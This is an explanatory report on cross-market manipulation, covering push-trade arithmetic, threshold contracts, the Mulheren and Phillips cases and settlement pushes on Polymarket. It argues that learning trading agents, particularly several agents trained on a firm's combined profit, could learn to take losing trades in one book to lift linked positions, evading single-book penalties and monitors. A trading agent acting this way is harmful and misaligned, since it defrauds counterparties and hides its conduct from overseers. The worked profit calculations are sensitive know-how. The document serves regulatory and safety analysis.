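# Market manipulation across venues and linked instruments by learning trading agents

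## Linked markets and the rewards of trading agents

Market manipulation is trading or placing orders to move a price to a level that ordinary supply and demand would not have produced. In cross-market manipulation, a trader moves a price in one market to profit from a holding in another market whose payoff depends on that price. The trader often accepts a loss on the trade that moves the price. Learning agents, which are programs that learn to trade by trial and error, add a further difficulty because designers usually specify their rewards and constraints for one market at a time.

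### One stock and its order book

A venue is any place where an instrument trades, such as an exchange or a prediction market. Most exchanges use an order book, which lists the waiting buy and sell orders for one instrument on one venue. These waiting orders are called limit orders, and each has a price attached. A market order trades at once against whatever is waiting. Suppose shares of an invented company, Arden, trade at about $100. The best waiting buyer offers $99.99, and sellers wait with 200 shares at $100.01, 500 at $100.02 and 800 at $100.05. The spread is the gap between the best buy and sell prices, $99.99 and $100.01, and the midpoint between them is $100.00.

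A trader who now sends a market order for 1,000 shares buys the 200, the 500 and then 300 of the 800, paying an average of $100.027 a share. The cheapest remaining seller asks $100.05, so the midpoint has risen two cents to $100.02. This rise is price impact, the change in a price that one's own trading causes. It may fade as new sellers arrive, or last if other traders take the purchase as a sign of good news.

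A lit venue is an exchange that displays its waiting orders. A dark pool hides its orders, sends no quotes to the public stream and publishes trades only after they occur, as the Congressional Research Service's *Dark Pools in Equity Trading* (2014) explains. According to *Can You Swim in a Dark Pool?* by FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, large investors wanted a place to trade big blocks without the market moving against them. Because a dark pool has no visible orders to set a price, it often takes its price from the lit venues. The broker StoneX notes that many pools match buyers and sellers at the best public quotes or at the midpoint. After the 1,000-share purchase above, a hidden order to sell Arden at the midpoint would fetch $100.02 instead of $100.00, even though nobody has yet traded in the dark pool.

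### Futures, options and benchmarks

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. The simplest is a future, which commits two parties to a trade at an agreed price on a later date. Futures on single American stocks disappeared in 2020 for lack of interest and came back in July 2026, when the exchange operator CME Group launched contracts on more than 50 large companies. *Traders are getting a new tool to wager on the biggest U.S. stocks* (Goyder and Doherty, 2026) previewed the launch. According to CME Group's *FAQ Single Stock futures*, a standard contract covers 100 shares and is settled in cash, so no shares change hands. Instead, one side pays the other an amount based on the stock's official closing price at its primary exchange on the expiry date.

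A trader who buys one Arden future at $100 gains $100 in total if the stock closes at $101 on the last day, and $2 if it closes at $100.02. The contract trades 23 hours a day, five days a week, but its final value depends only on that closing price.

A benchmark is a published price or rate, computed by a stated rule, that determines what other contracts pay. The rule may use a single closing price or average the trades over a longer window. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, point to a common weakness: the data behind a benchmark often comes from parties who stand to gain if it moves.

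An option gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to trade at a fixed price, called the strike. A call is the right to buy at that price, and a put is the right to sell at it. Before expiry, an option does not move dollar for dollar with the stock. Its delta is the amount its value changes when the underlying price moves by one unit. The *Futures Glossary* of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, gives the example of an option with a delta of 0.5, whose price should change by $0.50 when the underlying price moves by $1. A call on 100 Arden shares with that delta gains or loses about as much as 50 shares would. Puts have negative deltas because they gain value when the stock falls. Delta changes as the price moves and expiry approaches, so the comparison with shares holds only for small price moves.

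Options are cheap for the exposure they carry. India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), gives an example in an interim order that the National Stock Exchange of India circulated as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). The example comes from the order's primer on derivatives, which does not depend on its provisional allegations against a trading firm. With a stock at 100 rupees and one day to expiry, calls on two shares might together cost about 1 rupee and respond to the stock's price like one whole share. The same rupee spent on the stock itself would buy about a hundredth of that exposure.

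### Why a push in one market travels

Arbitrage is buying an asset in one market and selling an equivalent one in another to profit from a gap between their prices. It keeps the prices of Arden's shares, futures and options consistent with one another.

Anyone who wants exposure to Arden for the next three months can buy the future or buy the shares now and hold them. If holding $100 of stock for that time costs $1 in interest and brings in $0.40 in dividends, a fair price for the future is $100.60. If the future trades at $101.60, an arbitrageur can buy the shares, sell the future and keep $1 a share at expiry, less fees, whatever happens to Arden's share price in the meantime. Goyder and Doherty report that arbitrage funds in India buy shares and sell futures to capture this premium.

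If a trader buys enough Arden to lift the shares from $100 to $100.50, the fair price of the future rises to about $101.10, and a future still trading at $100.60 is 50 cents too cheap. Arbitrageurs buy the future and sell the shares, which raises one price and lowers the other until the two are back in line, somewhere between their old and new levels. Where they settle depends on how much trading each market can absorb. A thinly traded future will mostly follow the stock, while a very deep one may pull the stock most of the way back. Cross-impact is the change in one instrument's price caused by trading in another. It runs in both directions, since a large purchase of futures lifts the shares by the same route. Often the prices adjust without any arbitrage trade, because a dealer who sees the shares jump will reprice the future. According to SEBI's primer, the knowledge that arbitrageurs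 stand ready is enough to keep the markets together.

Option prices move with the future too. Buying a call and selling a put at the same strike gives the same payoff as agreeing to buy the stock at that strike on the expiry date, a relation known as put-call parity. With Arden's future at $100.60, a call struck at $100 should therefore cost about 60 cents more than the matching put. When the future rises to $101.10, the difference has to widen to about $1.10. With deltas of 0.5 and −0.5, the call gains 25 cents and the put loses 25 cents, which accounts for the 50-cent increase in the difference.

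Brokerage, taxes, exchange fees and the cost of margin allow prices to deviate somewhat from all of these relations. The link is exact when a contract specifies which price to use. A cash-settled future pays on the official close and a midpoint order in a dark pool trades at the midpoint, so neither needs an arbitrageur to link the prices. A would-be manipulator can use both kinds of link, but contractual links are more dependable.

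A push trade is a trade made in one market to move a price that matters to a position held in another. The linked position is the holding or waiting order whose value depends on that price. Losing money in one of the two markets is not by itself a sign of a push. An arbitrageur who owns Arden shares and has sold a future against them almost always loses on one or the other. The arbitrageur will also want to sell the shares at the close on expiry day, because the future settles at that day's closing price. SEBI accepts arbitrage, hedging and directional bets as legitimate in the same order in which it alleges manipulation.

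### What a trading agent observes, does and earns

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act, scoring the result and adjusting its behaviour towards higher scores. The reward function calculates the score. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation.

*Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that acts as a market maker, a trader who keeps buy and sell orders waiting at the same time, aiming to earn the spread between them. At each decision time, the agent observes the state of the market, cancels old limit orders, and places new limit and market orders. Its reward is the net cash flow from its own trades completed before the next decision, plus a final reward at the end of the session that depends on the state in which it finishes. Training searches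 for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

Other designs are broadly similar. The reward in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is based on the number of shares traded times the spread, and on the profit or loss on the shares the agent holds. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, Cheridito and Weiss (2025) instead train an agent to maximize expected revenue when buying or selling a given quantity in a simulated order book. A review of the field, *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control on Non-Stationary Limit Order Book Dynamics* (2025), found that most agents observe the best quotes or several levels of the book, commonly along with their own inventory, and mostly choose one pair of buy and sell quotes. Almost all the rewards in the review are based on profit and loss over a day or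 less, adjusted for the inventory the agent holds or has to liquidate.

Such adjustments discourage an agent from keeping a large, risky holding and are unrelated to manipulation. An Arden market maker that buys 100 shares at $99.99 and sells them at $100.01 earns a trading profit of $2. If its firm also owns 500 Arden futures, the trading profit in the agent's reward is still $2.

A designer who wants to keep an agent from some kind of conduct can penalise it or rule it out. A penalty changes the reward from r to r − λc, where c measures the conduct and λ is the penalty per unit. An agent that maximises reward will still offend if the conduct earns more than the penalty takes away. If each offence brings in $500 and the penalty is $200, the agent gains $300 by offending.

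A hard constraint prevents an agent from taking a forbidden action, however much reward the action would bring. In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), a filter called a shield restricts the agent to a permitted subset of its actions. The agent may earn less than an unrestricted one would. Trading agents already work under some limits of this kind. For example, the market maker in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* can commit at most a fixed number of lots at each decision.

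A cost budget is a halfway form in which the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected cost under a cap. *ProSh* (2025) gives a small example where the best policy within the budget picks a costly action and a safe one with equal probability, for an expected cost of 0.5 and a reward of 0.5. A conventional shield would rule out that policy by blocking the costly action outright. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats budgets and hard constraints together, as ways to make safety a design requirement "rather than an optional penalty". For market conduct they differ a good deal, because a budget can allow some violations. That is acceptable for wear on a machine, but a firm can hardly defend occasional price manipulation to a regulator.

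### When the profit lies outside the book

A single-book specification is a reward, penalty or constraint computed only from orders, trades and profit in one order book. The market-making and execution rewards above are single-book specifications, as is the cap on lots. Such specifications are sensible for research on how to quote or execute well in one market. They also offer some protection against manipulation, because an agent whose reward is its profit in Arden shares has no reason to lose money there to gain on a futures contract that its reward leaves out.

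The protection disappears once the reward includes profit from outside the order book while the penalties and limits still cover only that book. The effect of this outside profit depends in part on how it reaches the agent.

An agent that trades in several linked markets may learn to manipulate one to profit in another. Such an agent might place orders in both Arden shares and Arden futures, with the combined profit as its reward. During training, a loss in the shares is then offset by a gain in the futures, and the total does not show whether the loss was deliberate. However, the designer has access to both sets of orders and could write a penalty that takes both into account.

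An agent's reward can also include a position it does not trade. For example, an agent might place orders only in Arden shares while its reward includes the change in value of futures that somebody else bought earlier. Shearer and Rauterberg built a simulated market like this, with one manipulator whose outside holdings depended on a benchmark computed from the market's trades. They used deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) to generate some of the manipulator's strategies. The manipulator did worse in the market but considerably better on the holdings tied to the benchmark. It sent all its orders to one book, so a monitor of that book would have seen every order but not the outside holdings that motivated them.

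The hardest arrangement to monitor is a firm with several agents, such as one trading Arden shares and another trading Arden options. If each agent learns only from its own profit, the share agent has no incentive to move the share price at a loss, though the option agent may learn to profit from price moves the share agent happens to cause. If the firm instead trains both agents on their combined profit, or keeps whichever versions of the two raise the firm's total, the share agent has an incentive to take a loss that earns the option agent a larger gain. Neither agent's own trading record would then show both the loss and the gain.

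Companies can divide a trade in the same way without any learning agent. In an interim order circulated by the National Stock Exchange of India, SEBI alleged that one Jane Street company traded index stocks to benefit larger option positions at its affiliates, and it examined the four companies as a single group. US futures regulation follows a similar general principle. According to the CFTC glossary, the positions of traders who act in concert are combined for reporting and position limits. An equivalent rule for learning agents would have to define which of a firm's programs count as acting together, even though they may share only a reward.

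## Why a losing trade in one market can pay in another

A push trade usually loses money, because the trader's own buying raises the price they pay, and they sell after it has fallen back. The trader can still profit overall if the linked position is large enough. A short calculation gives the required size, and with small changes it applies to futures, options and any other contract whose value depends on the pushed price.

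### The arithmetic of a push

Suppose a trader holds Q units of a contract that pays the settlement price of a share. Shortly before settlement, the trader buys q shares, which raises the price by λq. Here λ is the price impact of buying one share, not the penalty it stood for earlier. Each contract unit now pays λq more, so the contract position gains λQq.

The shares lose money. If the price rises in a straight line as the trader buys, the first share costs the old price and the last costs λq more, which makes the average λq/2 above the old price. Suppose the rise fades after settlement and the trader then sells gradually at the old price. This round trip, the purchase and the later sale together, loses λq/2 on each of q shares, or λq²/2 in all. Other ways of trading change the fraction, so the general form of the loss is cλq², with c = 1/2 in this case. That gives:

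net profit = λQq − cλq²

The gain grows in proportion to the size of the push, but the loss grows with its square, so a small push is profitable and a very large one loses money. Buying one more share adds λQ to the gain and 2cλq to the loss. Net profit is highest when these amounts are equal, at q = Q/(2c). The net profit is then λQ²/(4c), and the loss is half the gain.

Take Arden again, at $100 a share, with λ = $0.00001, so that buying 1,000 shares lifts the price by one cent. The trader owns cash-settled futures on 100,000 shares, or 1,000 standard contracts. With c = 1/2 the best push is 100,000 shares, which lifts the price to $101. The trader pays an average of $100.50, later sells at $100 and loses $50,000. The futures pay an extra $1 on each of 100,000 shares, a gain of $100,000, so the trader nets $50,000. Larger and smaller pushes earn less:

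| Shares bought | Rise in settlement price | Loss on shares | Gain on futures | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $0.50 | $12,500 | $50,000 | $37,500 |
| 100,000 | $1.00 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 150,000 | $1.50 | $112,500 | $150,000 | $37,500 |
| 200,000 | $2.00 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |

The profit record for the shares shows that 100,000 shares were bought and later sold at a lower price, for a loss of $50,000. Someone who saw only that record might blame poor execution. The futures record shows a position bought earlier, no trades near the close and a gain of $100,000, which looks much like a successful bet on Arden. The trade earns a reward of −$50,000 if the reward covers only the share book and +$50,000 if it covers both books.

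Profit grows with the square of Q, so the number of positions included in a reward matters a great deal. An agent rewarded for futures on 10,000 shares would buy 10,000 shares and net $500. If its reward covered ten such positions across the firm, it would buy 100,000 shares and net the firm $50,000. A deeper market, where λ is smaller and each share moves the price less, reduces the profit from a push but not the most profitable number of shares to buy.

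*A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2021) attributes the ability to move a published price index to a willingness to lose money on the trades themselves, not to market power. A firm with a small market share can therefore move the index fairly far if it places its losing trades where they count towards it.

### What the formula assumes

The assumption that the price falls all the way back is unfavorable to the trader, who then has to sell at the old price. If the whole rise lasted, the trader's sales would move the price back down along the same line, and the trader would recover the full cost. Then c would be zero and the formula would give no best size for the push, so only the spread, the trader's capital and the number of shares on offer would limit the trade.

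Real prices probably lie in between. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied Bitcoin trading around the settlement of five-minute contracts on the prediction market Polymarket. Bitcoin's price reversed about a quarter of its last move within ten seconds if the contract had been close to even odds, and about a tenth otherwise. These figures reflect ordinary trading as well as suspected pushes, so they are only a rough guide to how quickly a push fades.

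Trading costs more if the trader sells all the shares at once after the price has fallen back, because the sale pushes the price down as far as the purchase pushed it up, which makes c = 1. The value of c is also 1 if the trader buys in a closing auction, where every buyer pays the final price, and sells gradually afterwards. In either case, the most profitable purchase in the Arden example is 50,000 shares, and the profit is $25,000.

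The spread and trading fees add a round-trip cost of s per share, so a push is profitable only if Q is larger than s/λ. At two cents a share, a trader with futures on 2,000 Arden shares or fewer cannot profit from a push. For a trader with futures on 100,000 shares, the same cost reduces the maximum profit only from $50,000 to $48,020.

Q must also be the trader's whole exposure to the settlement price. A trader who owns futures on 100,000 shares but owes another party the closing price of 100,000 shares gains nothing from raising that price. Onur and Reiffen (2019) modelled a futures market in which traders also hedge holdings of the underlying asset, and showed that the incentive to move the settlement price depends on the trader's position in the contract.

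The formula leaves out risk. Buying 100,000 Arden shares takes about $10 million, and bad news before the resale could cause a loss far larger than the profit expected from the push. The formula also applies only to a contract that pays dollar for dollar on a single settlement price, so contracts with a threshold payoff or an averaged price need separate treatment.

### The argument that manipulation defeats itself

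If the trader has no linked position, Q is zero and the formula leaves only the loss. Daniel Fischel and David Ross used a version of this point in *Should the Law Prohibit "Manipulation" in Financial Markets?* (1991) to argue that the law should drop the concept of manipulation. *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg, 2018) sets out the reasoning. Shares in a large company have close substitutes, so buying them should barely move the price. If the price does rise because others suspect that the buyer knows something, they will suspect the same when the buyer starts selling, and the price will fall again. The manipulator buys at the higher quote, sells at the lower one and loses on average, so anyone who tries this will eventually learn to stop.

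That is a good description of a learning agent whose reward covers only the share book. But Fox and colleagues dispute it even for a trader with no outside position. Dealers in an anonymous market cannot tell which orders come from informed traders, so almost any order moves the price a little. Dealers may also respond differently to buying and selling. Before an earnings announcement, for example, they react strongly to purchases because insiders may be behind them, and they react less to sales once the news is out. A trader who relies on this difference must predict it and takes a large risk, since real insiders may be trading the other way.

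A trader with a linked position can profit without any such difference. In the Arden example, the price falls all the way back and the trader still makes $50,000. The gain on the linked position only has to exceed the cost of the push, and Fox and colleagues think an outside interest of any real size would easily meet this condition.

Their example is *United States v. Mulheren*. Ivan Boesky and Carl Icahn held 6,715,700 shares of the conglomerate Gulf & Western, whose chairman had said the company would buy back Boesky's block only at the current price on the New York Stock Exchange. Boesky testified that he told the trader John Mulheren it would be great if the stock traded at $45. Mulheren's firm then ordered 75,000 shares, on a morning when only 32,000 had traded, and the price rose from $44.75 to $45. Within ten minutes, Boesky and Icahn called to accept the offer. They received $1,678,925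 more than they would have at $44.75. The stock closed that day at $43.63, and Mulheren lost $64,406.

A jury convicted Mulheren, but an appeals court reversed the conviction in 1991 because the evidence did not prove his purpose. Fox and colleagues use the case on the assumption that the jury was right. If it was, the gain was about 26 times the loss, and different people received the gain and bore the loss. Most of the loss came from the stock falling below its starting price, a risk the formula leaves out, rather than from price impact. If the firm had bought all 75,000 shares at $45 and sold them at the starting price of $44.75, it would have lost only $18,750.

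Thel (1993), in *$850,000 in Six Minutes*, had already cited the Mulheren case to argue against Fischel and Ross. As Fox and colleagues point out, the case answers only part of Fischel and Ross's argument. Mulheren's trades lost money, as Fischel and Ross would have predicted, and the case does not show whether a trader with no outside interest can profit.

Fischel and Ross also objected that a ban would deter honest trading, since nobody can reliably tell a manipulative purchase from any other. Fox and colleagues reply that a purchase just before the price determines an outside gain is easy to observe and would rarely have another purpose. That reply is too optimistic about hedged positions. When the arbitrageur sells Arden shares at the close on expiry day, the sale also lowers the settlement price of the futures sold against them. The futures position gains, but the shares fetch less by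 the same amount. A rule based only on the timing and direction of trades would catch the arbitrageur as well.

### Who sells to the manipulator

The formula takes the futures position as given, but somebody had to sell the trader those futures. If sellers knew a push to $101 was coming, they would ask for $101, and the trader would be left with only the loss on the shares.

Kumar and Seppi (1992), in *Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"*, showed that an investor with no private information can profit on average from manipulating a cash-settled futures market. In their two-period model, the investor first takes a futures position, then trades in the spot market, where the asset itself changes hands, to move the price used for settlement. The investor can do this even though cash settlement rules out corners and squeezes, older methods in which a trader gains control of the supply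 that futures sellers need for delivery.

The investor can move the spot price because some other traders do have private information, and a market maker cannot tell their orders from the investor's. According to Dai and colleagues, market makers break even in this model and the uninformed traders in the derivative bear the loss. These traders may have good reason to trade futures even on slightly unfavourable terms, for instance to hedge.

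Manipulation also makes the spot market more liquid. In their related model, Dai and colleagues explain that a late purchase that may come from a manipulator is less likely to reflect news, so the market maker raises the price by less in response. This lowers λ in the formula, which reduces the profit from a push.

Kumar and Seppi found that manipulators' profits drop to zero as their number grows, which gives some support to Fischel and Ross, who had expected competition to deter manipulation. However, manipulation still affects liquidity even in this limit, according to the abstract that the article shares with its working-paper version, Kumar and Seppi (1990). The abstract treats manipulation as a source of noise trading, meaning trades that reflect no information about the asset's value.

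### Competition and position size in Zhang's model

Zhang (2021), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, analyzed manipulation without assuming private information about the asset and asked how large a position a manipulator would choose. The volume of outstanding contracts can far exceed trading in the underlying asset. Zhang gives the example of natural gas at the Houston Ship Channel, where a benchmark was based on trades of about 1.4 million MMBtu (a unit of heat) a week. Outstanding futures settled against that benchmark exceeded 75 million MMBtu for many delivery months.

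The model has a large hedger who buys contracts but cannot trade the asset, like an airline that wants protection against fuel prices but has nowhere to store fuel. A small group of n spot traders can trade both, and a market maker trades only the contracts. All the traders first choose their contract positions, then learn the asset's value, v. The spot traders then bid for the asset in an auction whose price, p, settles the contracts. The more of the asset a trader buys, the more it costs to hold, and κ measures each trader's capacity to hold it.

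In equilibrium, a spot trader with Q contracts bids for this many units at each price:

Q/(n − 1) − κ(p − v)(n − 2)/(n − 1)

The first term is extra demand that exists only because the trader holds contracts. The second is ordinary bidding by a trader who knows that large orders move the price. Zhang proposes to define manipulation as the first term alone.

Suppose five spot traders each have κ = 100 units per dollar, and one of them holds 100 contracts while the others hold none. That trader bids for 25 more units at every price. The auction clears 6.7 cents above the asset's value, and the trader buys 20 units. The contracts gain $6.67. Overpaying for the asset costs $1.33 and holding it costs $2, so the trader nets $3.33. The loss on the asset is half the gain on the contracts, as in the Arden example. Zhang's trader keeps the asset instead of reselling it, but the push formula still fits,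 with λ = 1/300 and c = 5/2.

If ten traders share the same total capacity, c rises to 5. The trader with 100 contracts then buys only 10 units, lifts the price by 2.5 cents and nets $1.25. If total capacity doubles instead and there are still five traders, the trader still buys 20 units, but the price rises by only 3.3 cents and the profit halves. Regulators could therefore reduce manipulation by blocking mergers among spot traders, even if total capacity stayed the same.

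Traders who expect to move the settlement price have a reason to buy more contracts than they need. Zhang finds that they may "over-hedge", holding so many contracts that their exposure to the asset's price grows instead of shrinking. The risk of an ever larger position, including the risk that other traders will push the price the other way, stops them from buying even more. A cap on contract positions reduces the incentive directly.

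The hedger is left with a less reliable hedge, because the settlement price now depends partly on which contracts the spot traders happen to hold. Each spot trader gains on average from moving the price in their own favour, but is also exposed to the noise the others add to it. As a group, the spot traders can be worse off than if everybody had bid competitively, and in some settings a position limit would benefit everyone in the market.

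US regulators have mostly relied on messages that show what a trader intended. Zhang suggests asking instead whether the trader's spot-market conduct would still maximise profit if the trader held no contracts. This test suits learning agents, which may leave no messages about their plans. But it cannot settle a case alone, because the Arden arbitrageur also would not have sold at the close without the futures.

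The model also assumes that spot traders act independently. Zhang notes that colluding traders would manipulate more for each contract they hold, since a higher settlement price benefits everyone with a long position. Several agents trained on one firm's combined profit would have the same incentive without agreeing to collude.

### A bound for options at expiry

Aubert, Chevalier and Ly Vath (2026), in *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact*, studied a market maker who trades an option and hedges in the underlying asset, moving its price. They first consider the underlying alone. Any round trip there loses at least half the minimum spread on every share traded, plus a fixed fee for each trade. This measure counts only trading costs and leaves out changes in the value of the shares held. Buying first to raise the price for a later sale also loses money. (Trades across two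 assets with cross-impact raise a separate problem.)

At expiry the market maker may hold i options, counted as negative if it has sold them. Let L be the most that one option's payoff can change when the underlying moves by $1, which is 1 for an ordinary call. Let Δ stand here for the distance by which the market maker's trades have moved the final price. The options then gain at most |i|LΔ, and the bound on the extra profit is:

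extra profit ≤ |i|LΔ − δmΔ − (2m/H)Δ² − kH

In this expression, δ is the minimum spread, m is the number of shares in the order book per dollar of price, H is the number of trades and k is the fixed fee. The three subtracted terms are the cost of the spread, the cost of buying or selling at successively worse prices, and the fees. If |i|L is no larger than δm, no push can be profitable. The spread created the same kind of threshold for the Arden trader.

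In the paper's simulations, the order book holds 100 shares per dollar, the minimum spread is two cents and there is no fixed fee, so the threshold is two calls. A market maker with 50 calls could buy 24 shares in one trade, raise the price by 12 cents and gain $6 on the options. The purchase would cost $3.12, leaving a net profit of $2.88.

The formula caps the profit only for a given number of trades. With ten trades, the cap in this example is $28.80, but the true gain would be smaller because each trade widens the spread, while the formula uses only the minimum spread. Aubert and colleagues also penalise a market maker for deviating from its delta hedge, the holding of shares that offsets small changes in the options' value. That penalty builds up over time, so pushing the share price just before expiry would incur little of it.

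The bound also needs a stronger assumption than the paper states. Aubert and colleagues assume that the book holds at most m shares per dollar, but the step of their proof that converts shares traded into a price change requires at least m. The bound therefore holds in the simulations, where the depth is the same at every price until the book runs out, but it can fail in a thinner book. Suppose a stretch of the book holds only one share per dollar. Buying one share there raises the midpoint by 50 cents and costs about 51 cents on the paper's measure. Two calls that are already certain to pay out would together gain $1, so the trader would profit even though the stated condition rules that out.

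## Pushing a settlement price or benchmark

In a settlement push, a trader acquires contracts whose payout depends on a reference price, trades in the reference market while that price forms, collects the payout and then unwinds the trades.

The trader has to buy the contracts before sellers suspect a push, and then push the price during the settlement window, the period whose prices count towards the final value. If the trader pushes too early, the price has time to fall back.

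A trader can collect the payout from a cash-settled contract without trading, whereas selling many contracts in the market would drive their price down. After the window closes, the trader no longer needs the reference price to stay high and can sell what it bought slowly. Buying quickly and then selling slowly corresponds to c = 1/2 in the push formula.

### Payoffs with a threshold

The formula assumes a contract that gains a dollar for every dollar on the settlement price. Many contracts instead pay a fixed sum if the price reaches a threshold and nothing if it falls short. Suppose a trader holds N contracts that each pay $1 if Arden closes at or above the threshold, and the price is g dollars below it. Buying q shares raises the price by λq, so the trader needs g/λ shares. Putting that number into the cost of a push, cλq², gives cg²/λ. The push therefore pays if:

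N > cg²/λ

With Arden's λ of $0.00001 and c = 1/2, closing a gap of 10 cents takes 10,000 shares and costs $500, so anyone with more than 500 contracts profits. A gap of 20 cents takes twice as many shares and costs four times as much. A trader with 100,000 contracts could afford to close a gap of up to $1.41.

Pushing the price earns nothing unless it reaches the threshold, and pushing it further earns nothing extra. If traders push these contracts, the pushes should cluster when the price is already close to the threshold.

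Contracts that look likely to expire worthless are also cheap. If Arden is 10 cents short of the threshold near the close and the contracts trade at 5 cents, 10,000 of them cost $500. Pushing the price up costs another $500, and the contracts then pay $10,000.

The condition applies when the contracts would not pay out without the push and are certain to pay out with it. Otherwise, the expected gain in dollars is N times the increase in the probability of a payout. If the contracts already had a 60% chance of paying out, making the payout certain would add an average of 40 cents per contract, so the trader would need 1,250 contracts to cover a push that cost $500.

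### A barrier option on the rand

In *United States v. Phillips* (2025), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, upheld the fraud conviction of Neil Phillips, co-founder of the British hedge fund Glen Point Capital. In October 2017, when a dollar bought about 14 South African rand, the fund paid about $2 million for a one-touch barrier option on the exchange rate. The option would pay $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 rand at any moment up to 2 January 2018.

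Phillips expected the rand to strengthen if Cyril Ramaphosa became leader of South Africa's ruling party. Ramaphosa won on 18 December, and the dollar-rand rate fell to 12.52, then rose to between 12.70 and 12.90. Around midnight London time on 26 December, with only Asian markets open, Phillips told a banker in Singapore to sell dollars for rand until the rate fell below 12.50. The banker sold $725 million in less than an hour, and the rate fell from about 12.58 to 12.499. Phillips told him to stop and asked for proof of the price.

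The court's figures allow a rough estimate of what the push could have cost. If the rate fell in a straight line, Phillips sold his dollars at an average of about 12.54 rand. If the rate had then returned to 12.58, the fund would have lost about $2.3 million buying the dollars back, against a payout of $20 million. In fact, the rate rebounded to 12.545 within hours, and Phillips decided to hold the rand and wait.

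By 28 December the rate had fallen to 12.2678, and the fund could sell the rand it had kept at a profit. The option would therefore probably have paid out before it expired without any push, but Phillips could not have known that on the 26th, when the push made a possible payout certain. The fund held another one-touch option with a barrier at 12.25, and on the 28th his employee had a trader sell dollars again, this time needing only $35 million to reach the barrier.

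A one-touch option suits a push unusually well because its settlement window lasts the whole life of the contract. The holder can choose the most thinly traded hour in two months, when λ is high and closing a given gap costs least. The other side may resist the push. Morgan Stanley, one of whose companies ultimately had to fund the payout, was among those selling rand to Phillips that night, to hedge against the option triggering.

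Phillips's expert witness offered an innocent explanation called "replacing delta". An option that gains from a stronger rand gives its holder exposure to the currency, but once the barrier triggers, the payout is fixed and the exposure disappears. A trader who expects the rand to keep rising might buy rand to replace that exposure. A government expert testified that the trading did not fit this strategy, and Phillips had told the banker that he aimed to "trade thru" the barrier.

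The jury convicted Phillips of commodities fraud and acquitted him of conspiracy. The judge sentenced him to time served, two years of supervised release and a $1 million fine. The range under the sentencing guidelines was 78 to 97 months, but the judge took into account the harsh conditions of his month in a Spanish prison and thought that the calculated loss of $18 million overstated the seriousness of the offence. Phillips appealed, arguing that the jury should have been required to find that he created an artificial exchange rate. The Second Circuit found that the judge had not erred in refusing to require this. Phillips then petitioned the US Supreme Court.

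### Five-minute Bitcoin contracts

Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract has a threshold too, and a new contract opens every five minutes. It pays $1 if Bitcoin ends the five minutes at or above its starting price. Until August 2026, the starting and ending prices were each a single reading from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Dai and colleagues looked for price pushes on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. In the markets they checked, Binance's price finished on the same side of the threshold as the official result about 85% of the time.

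Polymarket launched the contract on 12 February 2026. The study compares trading from then until 8 April with trading from July to October 2025, before Polymarket offered any of these Bitcoin contracts. The main measure is net order flow, the absolute difference in dollars between purchases and sales by traders who trade immediately against waiting orders. After the launch, net order flow in the last ten seconds of each five-minute cycle rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the cycle. Price moves in those seconds grew by 15%. The partial price reversal after settlement did not appear in the earlier period.

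The rise was concentrated where the threshold formula predicts, in the roughly 6% of cycles where the contract still traded between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close. Late order flow on Binance, measured relative to the rest of the cycle, was about 3.9 times as high in these cycles as in the others. Binance's order book near the midpoint was also about 19% deeper, as the study's model predicts. Depth fell by about 64% on Polymarket, where a market maker risks selling to someone about to decide the outcome.

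Dai and colleagues identified likely pushes by dividing the net order flow in each cycle's last ten seconds by its typical level earlier in the same cycle. They labeled the top tenth of cycles (1,613 of 16,073) as manipulated. Late flow in these cycles was at least 16 times the usual level and averaged $1.7 million, compared with $68,000 in the rest.

Some of the large late orders went against the side that Polymarket's traders favoured. The underdog then won far more often than usual:

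| Favourite's price ten seconds before the close | Underdog's win rate after a large late push towards it | Underdog's win rate in normal cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 cents | 65.4% | 41.4% |
| 60 to 70 cents | 68.3% | 29.1% |
| 70 to 80 cents | 54.3% | 17.7% |
| 80 to 90 cents | 54.4% | 8.7% |
| 90 cents to $1 | 34.2% | 1.0% |

The last row covers 304 cycles, so large late orders preceded about 100 losses by a side that had looked almost certain to win. A large purchase raises the price whatever the buyer's motive, so the table is good evidence that late orders changed results but weaker evidence that traders intended them to.

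The orders that backed the favourite are harder to explain as manipulation. Among cycles with a favourite at 90 cents or more, 300 had a large push towards the favourite, almost as many as had one against it. Traders had little to gain from pushing towards the favourite, and it won slightly less often than in normal cycles. Some of these orders may have come from holders defending against an expected attack. But orders unrelated to the contract would also produce an even split, so the label "manipulated" probably includes a good deal of ordinary trading.

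Large late pushes were also more common at night and at weekends. A thin market has a high λ, which lowers the cost of crossing a threshold. However, the measure is biased towards quiet periods because it divides by the cycle's usual order flow.

### Whether the late orders were hedges

Dai and colleagues reject the explanation that market makers pushed the price across the threshold unintentionally, by buying Bitcoin in the last few seconds to hedge contracts they had sold that pay if Bitcoin rises. They give two reasons. First, a contract that is almost certain to win or lose barely responds to Bitcoin's price, so its seller has almost nothing to hedge, yet large orders reversed the expected outcome of some of these contracts. Second, market makers built up their positions gradually, to about 1,350 contracts by the last ten seconds, while cumulative order flow on Binance was still close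 to zero after 215 of the 300 seconds.

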